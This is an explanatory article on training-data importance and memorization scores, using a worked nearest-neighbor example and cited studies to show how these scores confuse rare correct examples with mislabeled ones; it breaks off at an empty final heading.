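# How training-data importance scores confuse useful examples with mistakes

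## What importance scores measure and how mistakes in the data distort them

An importance score measures how much one training example matters to a machine learning model. Researchers have proposed many such scores, some based on statistics and game theory and others on observing how a model learns. When the data contains mistakes, an example with the wrong answer can score as high as one that is the model's only source for something true, because both differ from the rest of the data and change the model more than an ordinary example does. Someone who relies on the score alone may delete the useful example and keep the mistaken one.

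### Examples, losses and gradients

In supervised learning, a model learns from examples that each pair an input with the desired answer, called the label. In a spam filter, an example from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, the input is an email and the label is "spam" or "not spam". For a language model, the label is often a whole written answer. People or software produce these labels, and some are wrong. The share of wrong labels in a dataset is called its label noise.

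Training adjusts the model's parameters, its internal numbers, until the predictions come close to the labels. The loss measures how far off the predictions still are. One common version squares each error. In the glossary's example of five predictions, four are off by 1 or 2 and one is off by 3, and that one error contributes 9 of the total loss of 16.

The gradient gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter moved slightly. Training shifts the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss, and every example adds its own gradient to the shift. For logistic regression, a simple classifier with two classes, the formulas are short enough to show what makes an example pull hard. Let p be the probability that the model gives to the recorded label, and x the list of numbers that make up the input:

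loss = −log p

size of gradient = (1 − p) × length of x

The first factor is 0.01 when p = 0.99 and 0.99 when p = 0.01, which makes the example's gradient about a hundred times as large. A wrong label lowers p, but so can a correct label in a region where the model has seen little data. Extreme input values also make the gradient larger. *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions* (Koh and Liang, 2017) concludes from the same formula that points with high training loss get more influence and that outliers can dominate the parameters.

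Labels can also be wrong in the validation set, the examples that the developer keeps out of training and uses to measure performance.

### What would change if this example were absent?

This question is the root of most importance scores, and leave-one-out retraining answers it directly. The developer trains the model on all the data, trains it again without one example, and compares the two. Write V(D) for the validation performance of a model trained on dataset D. Ghorbani and Zou (2019), in *What is your data worth?*, give the leave-one-out value of example i as

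V(D) − V(D without i)

A positive value means that the model does worse without the example. The value also depends on the rest of the data, the learning algorithm and the performance measure. Computing it for every example in a dataset of n examples takes n + 1 trainings (Hammoudeh and Lowd, 2022, *Training Data Influence Analysis and Estimation*), which is infeasible for large models. Most scores used in practice are estimates of this value or substitutes that take less compute.

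The leave-one-out value is positive for examples that help a chosen target and negative for those that harm it. Many popular scores are unsigned. The loss on an example and the size of its gradient both measure how strongly the example acts on the model, but not whether it helps or harms the target. Self-influence, also called the memorization score, is also unsigned, and measures how much training on an example changes the model's prediction on that example.

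A high importance score can be treated as a reason to keep an example or to suspect it is a mistake, depending on why the score was computed. One purpose is to reduce the computation needed to train on growing datasets. *Rank-Variance Scores for Importance Sampling and Data Pruning under Label Contamination* (2026) describes the standard approach, which is to keep only a fraction of the examples or to weight them, based on their loss or gradient size. Removing examples before a new round of training is called data pruning, and it usually keeps the highest-scoring ones. Another purpose is to clean the data. *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* (2025) ranks examples by self-influence and sends those at the top to human inspectors as probable errors.

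Another reason to score training examples is to decide how much to pay the people who supplied them. Ghorbani and Zou imagine 1,000 patients whose medical histories train a model for heart disease, and ask how to compensate each of them. Flawed scores cost money in this setting. In *Efficient Banzhaf-Based Data Valuation for k-Nearest Neighbors Classification*, Zhang, Oettershagen and colleagues (2026) warn that sellers in a data market could inject useless or mislabeled data to siphon off rewards.

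The newest use of importance scores is to trace a model's bad behavior back to the data that caused it. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026) ranks fine-tuning examples by how much they contribute to emergent misalignment, the broad harmful behavior that can appear after a model trains on narrow harmful data such as bad medical advice. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) uses attribution to adjust the strength of the same effect.

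### Four kinds of example

A redundant example is correct, and other training examples teach the same thing. Losing one of them costs little.

A rare example is also correct, but it comes from a group with few or no other members in the training data. *Dissecting Sample Hardness* (Seedat, Imrie and van der Schaar, 2024) calls such examples atypical and stresses that they are valid points which a developer should not automatically discard. The developer may even need to gather more of them. The paper distinguishes them from outliers, which come from a different source, such as a photograph of a dog in a collection of handwritten digits.

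Ambiguous or complex examples are hard even though their labels are defensible. An ambiguous photograph may show several objects when the dataset allows only one label. A complex group of examples may need more data or a more flexible model than the rest. *Characterizing Datapoints via Second-Split Forgetting* (Maini, Garg and colleagues, 2022) mixes small color photographs with handwritten digits, with the photographs as the complex group. A complex group can be large, so complex examples are not necessarily rare.

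A mislabeled example is one recorded with the wrong label or answer. Experimenters usually create mislabeled examples by changing labels at random, which is convenient but somewhat unrealistic. As Seedat and colleagues note, a person is more likely to label a car as a truck than as a dog. Real mistakes therefore tend to fall on examples that were already hard, so an example can be both hard and mislabeled.

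*A Tale Of Two Long Tails* (D'souza, Nussbaum and colleagues, 2021) recommends collecting more data similar to rare examples or giving them more weight, and cleaning noisy examples or giving them less weight. A developer who confuses the two may, for instance, give more weight to noisy examples and less to rare ones.

### One number, two causes

Seedat and colleagues express the difference in terms of probability. A rare example has an input that seldom occurs, but the usual relation between input and label still holds. A mislabeled example violates that relation, though its input may be common. The two properties are separate, but a typical scoring method returns one number per example, and the user picks a threshold and calls everything above it hard.

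Suppose, then, that a score s depends on how unusual the example is, u, and on whether its label is wrong, w:

s = f(u, w)

If f rises with both u and w, a very unusual example with a correct label can have the same s as a fairly ordinary one with a wrong label. Recovering w from s therefore requires knowing u, and estimating s more accurately does not remove this confounding.

D'souza and colleagues built versions of two standard image datasets in which 20% of the examples were atypical and 20% had shuffled labels, then ranked all examples by the probability the model gave to the recorded label. Under ordinary training, the two groups overlapped heavily, and the overlap grew until the ranking could not separate them by the end of training. Detectors built to find errors have a related bias. On datasets with unequal classes, *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* (2025) reports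 that discarding examples in order from least to most trusted removed minority-class examples faster than examples in general, unless the detector's confidence was calibrated beforehand. According to the survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning via Memorization and the Granular Long-Tail* (2025), some methods filter out rare but valid examples as outliers, while others augment corrupted data as if it were merely scarce.

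*Hard or Mislabeled?* (Guo, 2026) gives the best picture of which images rank as hardest. It uses the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, a large photograph collection whose labels people have independently rechecked twice. These images are held out rather than used for training, but the same problem arises because a classifier can fail on an image either because it is hard or because its label is wrong. Overall, 11.1% of the labels are wrong. Among the images that all 66 classifiers get wrong, 61% are mislabeled. Another 26% are correctly labeled but ambiguous because they show several labeled objects. Only 11% are correctly labeled photographs of a single kind of object in which no classifier names anything actually present, and these are the images that someone searching for hard cases wants.

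The reverse inference is weak too. Guo relates the quantities as follows:

share wrong among failures = share wrong overall × (share of wrong labels that end up among the failures ÷ share of all images that do)

The failures are 3.8% of all images. Putting in the numbers gives about 0.21 for the unknown term, the share of wrongly labeled images that are failures. For each of the remaining wrongly labeled images, roughly four in five, at least one classifier predicts the wrong label that was recorded. A low score therefore doesn't show that a label is correct, and even a high score is only weak evidence of an error.

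### A toy dataset worked in full

Eight training points on a line are enough to reproduce the problem. A 1-nearest-neighbor classifier gives any new input the label of the closest training point. Three points of class 0 lie at 0, 0.1 and 0.2, and three of class 1 lie at 10, 10.1 and 10.2. A rare but correctly labeled example of class 1 lies alone at −20. A mislabeled example at 0.35 belongs to class 0 but is labeled 1.

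Six test points serve as the validation set. Those at 0.05, 0.15 and 0.34 belong to class 0, and those at 10.05, 10.15 and −20.1 belong to class 1. With all the training data, the classifier gets five of the six right. It misclassifies the point at 0.34 because the nearest training point, at 0.35, is mislabeled.

A training point in the data is its own nearest neighbor, so the classifier reproduces its recorded label. If the point at −20 is removed, the nearest neighbor is the point at 0, and the prediction at −20 flips from 1 to 0. If the point at 0.35 is removed, the nearest neighbor is the point at 0.2, and the prediction at 0.35 also flips from 1 to 0. Both points therefore have a self-influence of 1. Removing any of the other six points doesn't change the prediction at that point's location. Even the point at 0.2, which is next to the mislabeled point at 0.35, has a closer neighbor at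 0.1 with the correct label.

Test accuracy distinguishes the rare point from the mislabeled one. Removing the rare point gives the test point at −20.1 the wrong label, that of the point at 0, and lowers accuracy to 4/6. Removing the mislabeled point gives the test point at 0.34 the correct label, that of the point at 0.2, and raises accuracy to 6/6.

| Training point | Recorded label | True class | Self-influence | Accuracy without it | Leave-one-out value |
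|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.1, 0.2 (each) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 5/6 | 0 |
| 10, 10.1, 10.2 (each) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 5/6 | 0 |
| −20 (rare) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4/6 | +1/6 |
| 0.35 (mislabeled) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 6/6 | −1/6 |

The sign comes entirely from the test points. Suppose the true class around −20 is 0, so that the lone training point there is also an error. The training data stays the same, and so does any score that uses only the training data. But the test point at −20.1 now has the label 0, so removing the training point at −20 raises accuracy from 4/6 to 5/6, and that point's value changes from +1/6 to −1/6. Feldman (2019), in *Does Learning Require Memorization?*, similarly argues that one cannot tell from a single isolated sample whether it represents a small group worth learning or is a negligible outlier.

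### Why many examples score zero

Six of the eight toy points have a leave-one-out value of zero, but they are still useful. Deleting the points at 0, 0.1 and 0.2 together lowers accuracy from 5/6 to 3/6. Each scores zero only because the other two keep accuracy unchanged when it alone is deleted. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (Brajovic, Kreplin and Huber, 2026) reports the same pattern for a small neural network and eight training points in four clusters, where only the point that was alone in its cluster had a nonzero value.

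Duplicates also hide errors, so leave-one-out is poor at detecting repeated mistakes. When Zhang and colleagues copied every point in a small two-dimensional dataset, all the leave-one-out values fell to zero. Adding a second copy of the mislabeled point to the toy dataset would likewise reduce its self-influence and leave-one-out value to zero, because removing either copy would leave the other in place and the test point at 0.34 would stay wrong.

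Training a neural network twice on identical data gives somewhat different models, because the starting parameters and the order of the examples are random. Removing one example usually has a smaller effect than this randomness. According to Hammoudeh and Lowd, estimating one example's effect to within a standard deviation of σ takes on the order of 1/σ² trainings, so halving the error takes four times as many. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) compared predicted and actual leave-one-out changes for a small network and found a correlation close to zero between individual runs. Averages over a very large number of runs revealed small but real shifts, which the attribution method predicted. A value near zero after a few trainings may therefore reflect a redundant example, a duplicated error or too few trainings.

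## Memorization and self-influence: rare and mislabeled examples score alike

Feldman gives the memorization score, or self-influence, an exact definition. For example i, with input x_i and recorded label y_i, it is

mem(i) = Pr[h(x_i) = y_i, trained with i] − Pr[h(x_i) = y_i, trained without i]

Here h is the trained model, and the probabilities are over the random starting parameters and other randomness in training. If a network gives a photograph its recorded label in 95% of the training runs that include the photograph and 15% of the runs that leave it out, the score is 0.8. Feldman counts a label as memorized when the score exceeds a fixed constant such as 0.5.

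The formula does not include the true label. A high score means only that the model fits the recorded label and would be unlikely to predict it from the other training examples alone. This happens when an example is mislabeled but its neighbors are labeled correctly, or when a correctly labeled example has no neighbors. Averaged over the examples and over random draws of the dataset, the score equals the expected gap between training accuracy and test accuracy. A network that fits all its training labels but classifies 70% of new images correctly therefore has an average score of about 0.3.

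### The long-tail argument

The most accurate image classifiers usually fit 95 to 100% of their training labels, including wrong ones. In traditional learning theory, fitting outliers and wrong labels wastes the model's capacity, so developers should discourage it. Feldman explains the close fit by the make-up of the data.

A class such as "bird" contains many groups, which differ by species, viewing angle, and background, like foliage or sky. A few groups are common and many are rare, a pattern researchers call a long tail. The learner has no prior information about how common each group is. Some groups will appear exactly once in a dataset.

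A group with only one training example may make up around 1/n of all data, in which case memorizing that example's label is likely to improve predictions for the whole group and lower the error rate by about 1/n. If the group is far rarer than that, memorizing the label gains almost nothing. One sample isn't enough to tell which case applies. A learner that doesn't memorize single examples avoids the useless ones, but it also loses accuracy on every real minority that the data represents only once.

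Feldman proves this for a simplified setting with N distinct points, each standing for a whole group. Every point gets its frequency at random from a list of possible frequencies, and all labels are correct. Whatever the learning algorithm, its expected error is then at least

lowest achievable error + τ₁ × expected number of single examples that the model gets wrong

The quantity τ₁ is the average true frequency of a point that has turned up exactly once in n samples. Writing α for a frequency drawn at random,

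τ₁ = E[α²(1 − α)^(n−1)] ÷ E[α(1 − α)^(n−1)]

The factor α(1 − α)^(n−1) is proportional to the chance that a point with frequency α appears exactly once in the training data, so the formula gives more weight to frequencies that make a single appearance more likely.

Feldman calculates how much error a model adds by not memorizing single examples when the data follows a Zipf distribution, in which the i-th most common point has a frequency proportional to 1/i. With 50,000 points and 50,000 samples, τ₁ is about 0.47/n, roughly five times the frequency of the rarest point. About 17% of the samples are single examples. If there are ten equally common classes and the model guesses on the single examples, it gets 90% of them wrong, which adds 0.9 × 0.17 × 0.47, or about 7 percentage points, to an optimal error of about 15%. The added error nearly disappears if no group has a frequency near 1/n,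 even when the data contains many extremely rare points.

The proof rests on assumptions that real data only partly meets. Labels must be hard to infer from the other examples, since otherwise a model could get a single example right without memorizing it. For photographs, where no two inputs are identical, the proof also requires that the model's prediction on a training example tend to agree with its predictions on the rest of the group, a property Feldman calls coupling. Feldman shows that coupling holds for linear classifiers in high dimensions when the groups are different enough from each other. For deep networks, the paper argues only that coupling is likely.

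An extension of the theorem covers wrong labels. The added error from not fitting an example that is alone in its group is scaled down by a margin, which is the probability that the recorded label is right minus the probability of the next most likely label. With two classes and an 80% chance that the label is right, the margin is 0.6. As long as the margin is positive, the best policy is to fit all such examples, including those with wrong labels. This justifies the policy, but it doesn't make any particular wrong label useful. When a mislabeled example belongs to a group with many other members, the model can learn the correct label from them, so memorizing the wrong one is unnecessary and can do harm.

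Privacy research provided some support for the theory before anyone tested it directly. Differentially private training limits how much any single example can affect the model, and therefore limits memorization. Feldman cites results in which this training lowered accuracy from 99.2% to 98% on handwritten digits and from 92.8% to 82.7% on photographed house numbers.

### Testing the theory on photographs

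Feldman and Zhang (2020) ran the original test in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*. Applying the definition literally to a dataset of 50,000 examples would require training millions of models. Instead, they trained each model on a random 70% of the data and, for each example, compared the models that had trained on it with those that had not, so every model helped to score every example. They used 2,000 models for ImageNet and 4,000 each for MNIST (handwritten digits) and CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 classes).

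On ImageNet, about 32% of the training examples scored 0.3 or more. Training without them lowered test accuracy by about 3.4 percentage points, compared with 2.6 points for a random set of the same size. Feldman and Zhang suggest that most examples in a random set are easy and that removing them doesn't lower accuracy. They found a mix of atypical, highly ambiguous and mislabeled images among those with scores near 1. The 3.4-point drop is therefore a net effect. Removing the atypical images presumably lowered accuracy by more than that, and removing the mislabeled ones may have partly offset the loss.

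The theory also predicts, more specifically, that particular memorized examples should help with particular test images. Feldman and Zhang searched for pairs from the same class in which the training image had a memorization score of at least 0.25 and training on it raised the chance of classifying the test image correctly by at least 0.15. They found 1,641 such pairs in ImageNet, involving 1,462 test images. Of these test images, 1,298 depended this strongly on only one training image.

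They then retrained on CIFAR-100 without the training images from its 1,015 pairs. Test accuracy fell from 76.06% to 73.52%. On the 888 test images in the pairs, accuracy fell from 72.14% to 45.38%, which accounts for 2.38 of the 2.54 points lost overall. These memorized images were useful almost entirely for the test images that resembled them, as the theory predicts.

Part of the benefit comes from flaws in the benchmarks. When a training image raised the chance of a correct answer on a test image by more than 0.4, the two were almost always near-duplicates or photographs from the same session. CIFAR-100 has many such pairs. But more than 80% of the pairs fell below 0.4, and most of those looked alike without coming from the same set of photographs.

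### When memorizing helps and when it hurts

In *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks*, Becker, Konrad and colleagues (2026) intervened in training instead of deleting data. They gave every image an extra, random label and added an output layer that tried to predict it. Since a random label is unrelated to the picture, the layer can succeed only if the network's internal representation identifies individual images. They penalized the network whenever the layer succeeded.

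The penalty raised test accuracy on ImageNet by 1.5 points, to 68.5%, and lowered it on CIFAR-100. Becker and colleagues attribute part of the CIFAR-100 drop to near-duplicates between its training and test images. The penalty helped only when the network trained on a large share of ImageNet, and it helped considerably when the researchers added wrong labels. On a version of ImageNet in which some classes have very few images, the penalized network failed to learn classes with fewer than 80 training images.

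The gain on full ImageNet doesn't necessarily contradict the drop that Feldman and Zhang measured on the same dataset, because the two groups measured different things. On CIFAR-100, the correlation between an image's memorization score and the network's accuracy on that image's random label was only 0.08. An image can have a memorization score near zero even if the network retains enough detail to recognize it, because the network would have predicted its class correctly without training on it.

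Memorizing rare data may also help with inputs that resemble no single training example. *Memorizing Long-Tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* (Zhou, Ma and Ge, 2025) studies a linear model in which each example combines a few features, some common and some very rare. It analyzes the solution that fits the training data as closely as possible with the smallest parameters. That solution recovers most of the features that appear only once, because an example with one rare feature usually has no other, and the model has already learned the effect of the common ones. The model can then handle combinations of rare features that never occurred together in training.

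In this model, when the label noise has variance σ², the error on an example that combines t features, each seen once, is at most about σ²t. Memorizing clean labels adds no error and makes new combinations possible, but when labels are noisy, the model memorizes the noise along with each rare feature, and the errors add up when it combines them.

Zhou and colleagues checked this with neural networks that had to add three handwritten digits, where 9 was the rarest digit. They also inserted characters from Omniglot, a collection of handwritten alphabets, so that each kind of character appeared exactly once. A network that processed each image separately before combining the results could handle test cases with two of these characters, provided it had memorized the training data. Networks did much worse if strong regularization prevented memorization, or if they processed the three images as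 one. The benefit of memorization therefore depends on the architecture, and the tasks are far simpler than real ones.

### Self-influence from gradients

Training thousands of large networks is impractical, so Feldman and Zhang tried training the whole network once and then retraining only its last layer on the random subsets. This was 720 times faster per model, but it found only 38 CIFAR-100 images with a score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 for the full method. It missed the rest because the network had already memorized them in its earlier layers.

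The more common shortcut uses gradients from a model that the developer has already trained. Let g be the gradient of the loss on one example, and let H be the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the average training loss curves around the final parameters. Removing the example from a dataset of n examples shifts the parameters by about H⁻¹g ÷ n. Multiplying that shift by g gives the resulting change in the example's own loss:

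self-influence ≈ gᵀH⁻¹g ÷ n

This number cannot be negative at a proper minimum of the loss, so the score is unsigned. By this estimate, removing any example from the training data raises the loss on that example, whether its label is right or wrong.

For logistic regression, where the gradient's size is (1 − p) times the length of the input x, the formula becomes

self-influence ≈ (1 − p)² × xᵀH⁻¹x ÷ n

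The term (1 − p)² is large when the model gives the recorded label a low probability p. The term xᵀH⁻¹x is large when the input lies in a direction that few training examples share, because the loss has little curvature there. The score multiplies the two terms, so the score alone doesn't show whether an example has a poorly fitting label or a rare input. Ignoring the division by n, an ordinary input with a wrong label, p = 0.1 and xᵀH⁻¹x = 1 scores 0.81. An unusual input with a correct label, p = 0.5 and xᵀH⁻¹x = 3.24 also scores 0.81.

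TracIn, a popular alternative, leaves out the Hessian and averages the squared length of the gradient over several saved versions of the model. Other measures of an example's contribution are also higher for rare examples. *On Information Captured by Neural Networks* (Harutyunyan, 2023) measured how much information an example gives a network that the rest of the data does not. In a dataset of pets and deer with few cats, cat images scored higher on average than dog images.

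### What tests with planted errors show

Using self-influence to find wrong labels started with Koh and Liang. They took 4,147 emails labeled as spam or not spam, flipped a random 10% of the labels and trained a logistic regression model. They then simulated a person who checks the emails in order of self-influence and corrects any flipped label. This repaired the dataset with fewer checks than going through the emails at random or in order of training loss.

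Later researchers repeated this design with larger models. *Scaling Up Influence Functions* (Schioppa, Zablotskaia and colleagues, 2021) made the Hessian calculation practical for networks with hundreds of millions of parameters. The researchers randomly relabeled 20% of a sample of MNIST digits and measured the AUC, the chance that a mislabeled example ranks above a correctly labeled one. Most methods scored between 95% and 99.7%, and plain TracIn did best.

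Errors were harder to find in translation data. Among 4,096 German-English sentence pairs, 256 of which had shuffled translations, the best AUC was 93.8%. Average precision, which drops when correct examples rank above wrong ones, was 54.4%, compared with as much as 98.7% on MNIST. Errors made up a smaller share of the translation data, which by itself lowers average precision. Even so, a person checking the ranked list from the top would have come across many correct translations early on.

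Tests from 2025 still plant random errors:

- *f-INE* (2025) relabels 20% of MNIST at random. Its new score finds about as many of the errors as TracIn and 3.83% more than influence functions.
- *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution* (2025) deliberately mislabels 10% of the training data and defines the ideal method as one that ranks all of these examples at the top.
- *Revisiting Data Attribution for Influence Functions* plants 10% random errors in four image datasets, and also looks at MNIST as it comes. Of the 20 unaltered digits with the highest self-influence, 16 were wrongly labeled or ambiguous.

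Jørgensen, Weng and Bigdeli (2026), in *Detecting Labeling Bias Using Influence Functions*, tested slightly more realistic errors by flipping 20% of the labels in one class. They detected nearly 90% of the mislabeled digits in MNIST. In CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, the mislabeled images consistently had higher scores.

These results show that self-influence finds random label errors in otherwise clean data. Most examples are ordinary, so a random flip usually hits one that has many correctly labeled neighbors, and this kind of error is the easiest for the score to detect. MNIST makes the task even easier because its long tail is small, so few rare digits score as high as the errors. Feldman and Zhang found only 35 pairs in MNIST that met their criteria, compared with 1,015 in CIFAR-100.

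The usual way of grading the tests also hides the problem, because every correct example near the top of the list counts as the same false alarm, whether it is a redundant digit or the only picture of its kind. A method could find 90% of the errors and still flag most of the examples from a small minority group as errors. The check on unaltered MNIST is more realistic, but it combines wrong labels with ambiguous digits and covers only 20 images.

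### Self-influence on noisy text

Bejan, Sokolov and Filippova (2023), in *Make Every Example Count*, examined self-influence on text data with naturally occurring errors. They first checked whether the scores were stable, since a score that changes with every training run cannot describe the data. Earlier work had found that the influence of one example on another was very unstable. When training conditions changed, the lists of the most influential 10% of examples overlapped by at most about 33%.

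Self-influence did much better. The table shows results for an influence-function estimate of self-influence on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries with answers from Wikipedia. The ranges cover different choices of which network layers to include.

| Difference between the two models | Overlap of the top 10% | Rank correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Batch size, data order and starting parameters | 78–88% | 0.78–0.93 |
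| 220 million or 770 million parameters | 42–68% | 0.43–0.63 |
| Type of attention mechanism | 42–61% | 0.29–0.59 |

On Paracrawl, a very noisy collection of translations from the web, the overlap between runs of the same architecture was lower, at 41 to 65%. The scores therefore depend partly on the model, so a list of suspect examples from a small network is a poor guide to what a larger one would memorize.

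Stable self-influence scores don't show that the highest-scoring examples include errors. Bejan and colleagues tested this in two ways on Natural Questions, first with the familiar method of shuffling the answers of 10% of the examples. With the best choice of layers, 94% of the shuffled examples were in the top 30% of self-influence scores, but only 29% were in the top 20%, not far above the 20% expected by chance. They suspect that other kinds of outliers had the highest scores.

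Among 205 examples that experts had checked by hand, none of the natural label errors had a self-influence score in the top 20%, and most had low or middling scores. This is the most serious evidence against self-influence as an error detector, although the sample is small. About 16% of the dataset's annotations are wrong, which suggests only about 30 errors among the 205.

Removing the highest-scoring examples had mixed results, as expected if they include both useful and harmful ones. Removing the top 10% of Natural Questions lowered the F1 score, a measure of overlap with the correct answers, from 63.97 to 63.06 on test data from the same source. Removing the top 5% raised it from 20.55 to 23.52 on a different set of questions. One explanation the researchers offer is that test data from the same source contains the same systematic errors as the training data, so a model scores higher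 by learning them.

They also tried keeping all the data. They sorted the examples into ten groups by self-influence, and an algorithm adjusted each group's sampling rate during training. This gave an F1 score of 64.33 on Natural Questions, slightly higher than the score from training on everything in random order.

### Repeated errors hide each other

Natural errors often come in groups. Several annotators may misread the same instruction, or a website may repeat one false statement on many pages. Self-influence is poorly suited to finding such errors, because when one example is removed, the model can still learn the same error from the others.

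In the toy dataset from the previous section, adding a second copy of the mislabeled point reduces the self-influence of both copies to 0. A near copy, such as a mislabeled point at 0.36 next to the one at 0.35, has the same effect. The rare correct point at −20 is then the only one that still scores 1, so a person who inspects the top of the list finds the one example the dataset must keep and misses both errors. Removing both errors together would raise test accuracy from 5/6 to 6/6.

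Becker and colleagues make the same observation about real networks. If two examples of one class are very similar to each other but unlike everything else in the dataset, neither will get a high memorization score, even if the network has memorized both. They conclude that the score measures how unique an example is, or how well the model generalizes to it from the rest of the data. Two similar, correct examples from a rare group can therefore score near zero, even though the model would not learn the group if both were deleted.

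Feldman and Zhang's random subsets reduce the effect but don't remove it. Suppose a model reproduces a wrong label only if at least one copy of the error is in its training data. With one copy, the score is 1. With two, the other copy is missing from about 30% of the subsets, and the first copy makes a difference only in those subsets, so each scores about 0.3. With three, both of the other copies are missing from about 0.3 × 0.3 of the subsets, so each scores about 0.09. Two copies would barely pass Feldman and Zhang's threshold of 0.25, and three would fall well below it.

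Gradient-based scores also decline. In logistic regression, each extra copy of a mislabeled example raises the probability p that the model assigns to the wrong label, which shrinks (1 − p)². It also adds training data in the direction of that input, which usually shrinks xᵀH⁻¹x. An error common enough for the model to learn as a pattern therefore scores like any other well-supported example. This may be one reason the real mistakes in Natural Questions scored so low.

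## Pruning by difficulty when some labels are wrong

Difficulty scores measure how badly or how unstably a model fits each example during training. They take far less computation than Feldman and Zhang's self-influence scores, which require training thousands of models. Developers who prune data by difficulty usually discard the easiest examples as redundant and keep the hardest. Mislabeled examples are hard to fit, so this rule tends to keep them, and their share of the data grows as pruning removes correctly labeled ones.

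### The gradient norm and the error norm

Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, introduced two of the best-known difficulty scores. GraNd, short for gradient norm, is the expected length of an example's loss gradient g at a chosen point in training:

GraNd(x, y) = E‖g(x, y)‖

The expectation E is over the randomness in training. Paul and colleagues estimate it by averaging ten runs, because pruning with scores from a single run works noticeably worse.

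The error norm, EL2N, needs only the model's output. Let p(x) be the list of probabilities that the model gives to the classes, and let y be the recorded label, written as a list with a 1 for that class and a 0 for every other class. Then

EL2N(x, y) = E‖p(x) − y‖

The two scores are related because the gradient is a sum with one term per class, and each term's size depends on the model's error on that class. If the terms are otherwise similar in size and roughly perpendicular, the length of the gradient is roughly proportional to the length of the error vector. Paul and colleagues found that this holds after a few epochs (passes through the training data).

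Suppose a model gives two classes equal probability, p = (0.5, 0.5). If the recorded label is class 1, the error is (−0.5, 0.5) and EL2N is √0.5, or about 0.71. If the model instead gives class 1 a high probability, with p = (0.9, 0.1), but the recorded label is class 2, the error is (0.9, −0.9) and EL2N is √1.62, or about 1.27. The highest possible score is √2, or about 1.41.

Like self-influence, this score does not use the true class. An ordinary photograph of a dog mislabeled "cat" and an unusual photograph of a cat with the correct label both score 1.27 if the network is 90% sure that each shows a dog.

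With more than two classes, EL2N also depends on how the network divides the remaining probability among the classes other than the recorded label. If there are ten classes and the recorded label has probability 0.1, the score is again 1.27 when a single other class has the remaining 0.9, but only 0.95 when the other nine share it equally. The loss is the same in both cases. When an ordinary image is mislabeled, the network usually puts most of the remaining probability on its true class. EL2N can therefore rank that image above a correctly labeled one for which the network spreads probability over many classes.

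### An upper limit with no direction

The argument for keeping examples with a high GraNd score comes from a lemma about a single training step. Choose any other example as the target, and compare how fast its loss changes with and without training example j in the step. The difference is the effect of example j, and the lemma limits its size:

size of the effect of j on the target's loss ≤ c × ‖g_j‖

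Here c is the length of the target's gradient times the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. Since c is the same for every training example, ranking examples by gradient length also ranks them by this upper limit. An example with a very short gradient cannot change the loss on any target much in that step, which is a good reason to discard it.

The lemma gives no comparable reason to keep an example with a long gradient. The actual effect depends on the angle between the two gradients, which the limit leaves out. Suppose the target's gradient is (1, 0) and the learning rate is 0.1. Three training examples have gradients (5, 0), (−5, 0) and (0, 5). All three gradients have length 5, so the limit is 0.5 for each example. To a first approximation, the first example lowers the target's loss by 0.5, the second raises it by 0.5, and the third leaves it unchanged.

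GraNd is thus an unsigned score, even when averaged over more runs. Paul and colleagues acknowledge that the limit is loose, since the gradients of high-scoring examples may cancel out.

The first version of their paper also reported that GraNd worked before any training. Andreas Kirsch, a researcher at Oxford, traced this result to a software bug, and the corrected version reports that scores from untrained networks do poorly. An untrained network has no information about which labels go with which images, so in theory its GraNd scores should not depend on the labels.

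### Counting how often a model forgets an example

In *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018) track each example throughout training instead of scoring it at one moment. A forgetting event occurs when the network misclassifies an example that it classified correctly the last time the example came up in training. An example classified right, wrong, right, wrong has two forgetting events.

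A network can't forget an example it never gets right, so such an example has no forgetting events. Ranking by that count alone would put it among the easiest examples. Toneva and colleagues instead rank it as if the network had forgotten it infinitely often. This choice matters when the data contains wrong labels, because a network may never fit some of them.

In CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, 31% of the 50,000 training images had no forgetting events in any of five runs. In MNIST, the share was 92%. The counts of forgetting events per image were also stable, with an average correlation of 0.89 between runs.

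Toneva and colleagues then changed 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random. The most forgotten images were now mislabeled ones, and the network forgot every mislabeled image at least once or never learned it.

### Early results on mostly correct labels

Researchers used both kinds of score to identify much redundant data in standard image datasets, where few labels are wrong. Toneva and colleagues removed the 30% of CIFAR-10 that the network forgot least, and accuracy stayed about the same. Paul and colleagues removed half of CIFAR-10 using EL2N scores from early in training, and accuracy rose slightly.

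Both papers also contain signs that some of the highest-ranked examples may hurt training. Toneva and colleagues removed blocks of 5,000 images, ordered by increasing number of forgetting events. Removing blocks with more forgetting events reduced accuracy more, but the damage shrank for the most forgotten images. They suggest that some of these images hurt the model and may be outliers or mislabeled.

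Paul and colleagues sorted CIFAR-10 by EL2N and trained on a window containing 40% of the images, moving it step by step from the easiest images toward the hardest. Accuracy rose until the window reached the very highest scores. The best window left out the highest-scoring images, about 500 of them, or 1% of the dataset. After they randomized 10% of the labels, the best window left out more of the highest-scoring images.

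The benefit of leaving out the top images depended on how much other data remained. When the window held 50% of the images instead of 40%, leaving out the top scorers no longer improved accuracy on the clean dataset. Finding the best window also requires a validation set with trustworthy labels and a new training run for every position tried. Paul and colleagues advise caution about discarding high scorers without a validation set, because some may be rare examples the model must memorize.

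It is unclear how closely these scores follow self-influence. Paul and colleagues found no correlation between EL2N and the memorization scores of 1,015 CIFAR-100 images that Feldman and Zhang supplied. *Beyond neural scaling laws* (Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues, 2022) found a rank correlation above 0.7 on ImageNet. The choice of images may explain the difference. If the 1,015 images are those from Feldman and Zhang's pairs, all of them had memorization scores of at least 0.25, and such a narrow range can hide a correlation that exists across a whole dataset.

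### The rankings fail when many labels are wrong

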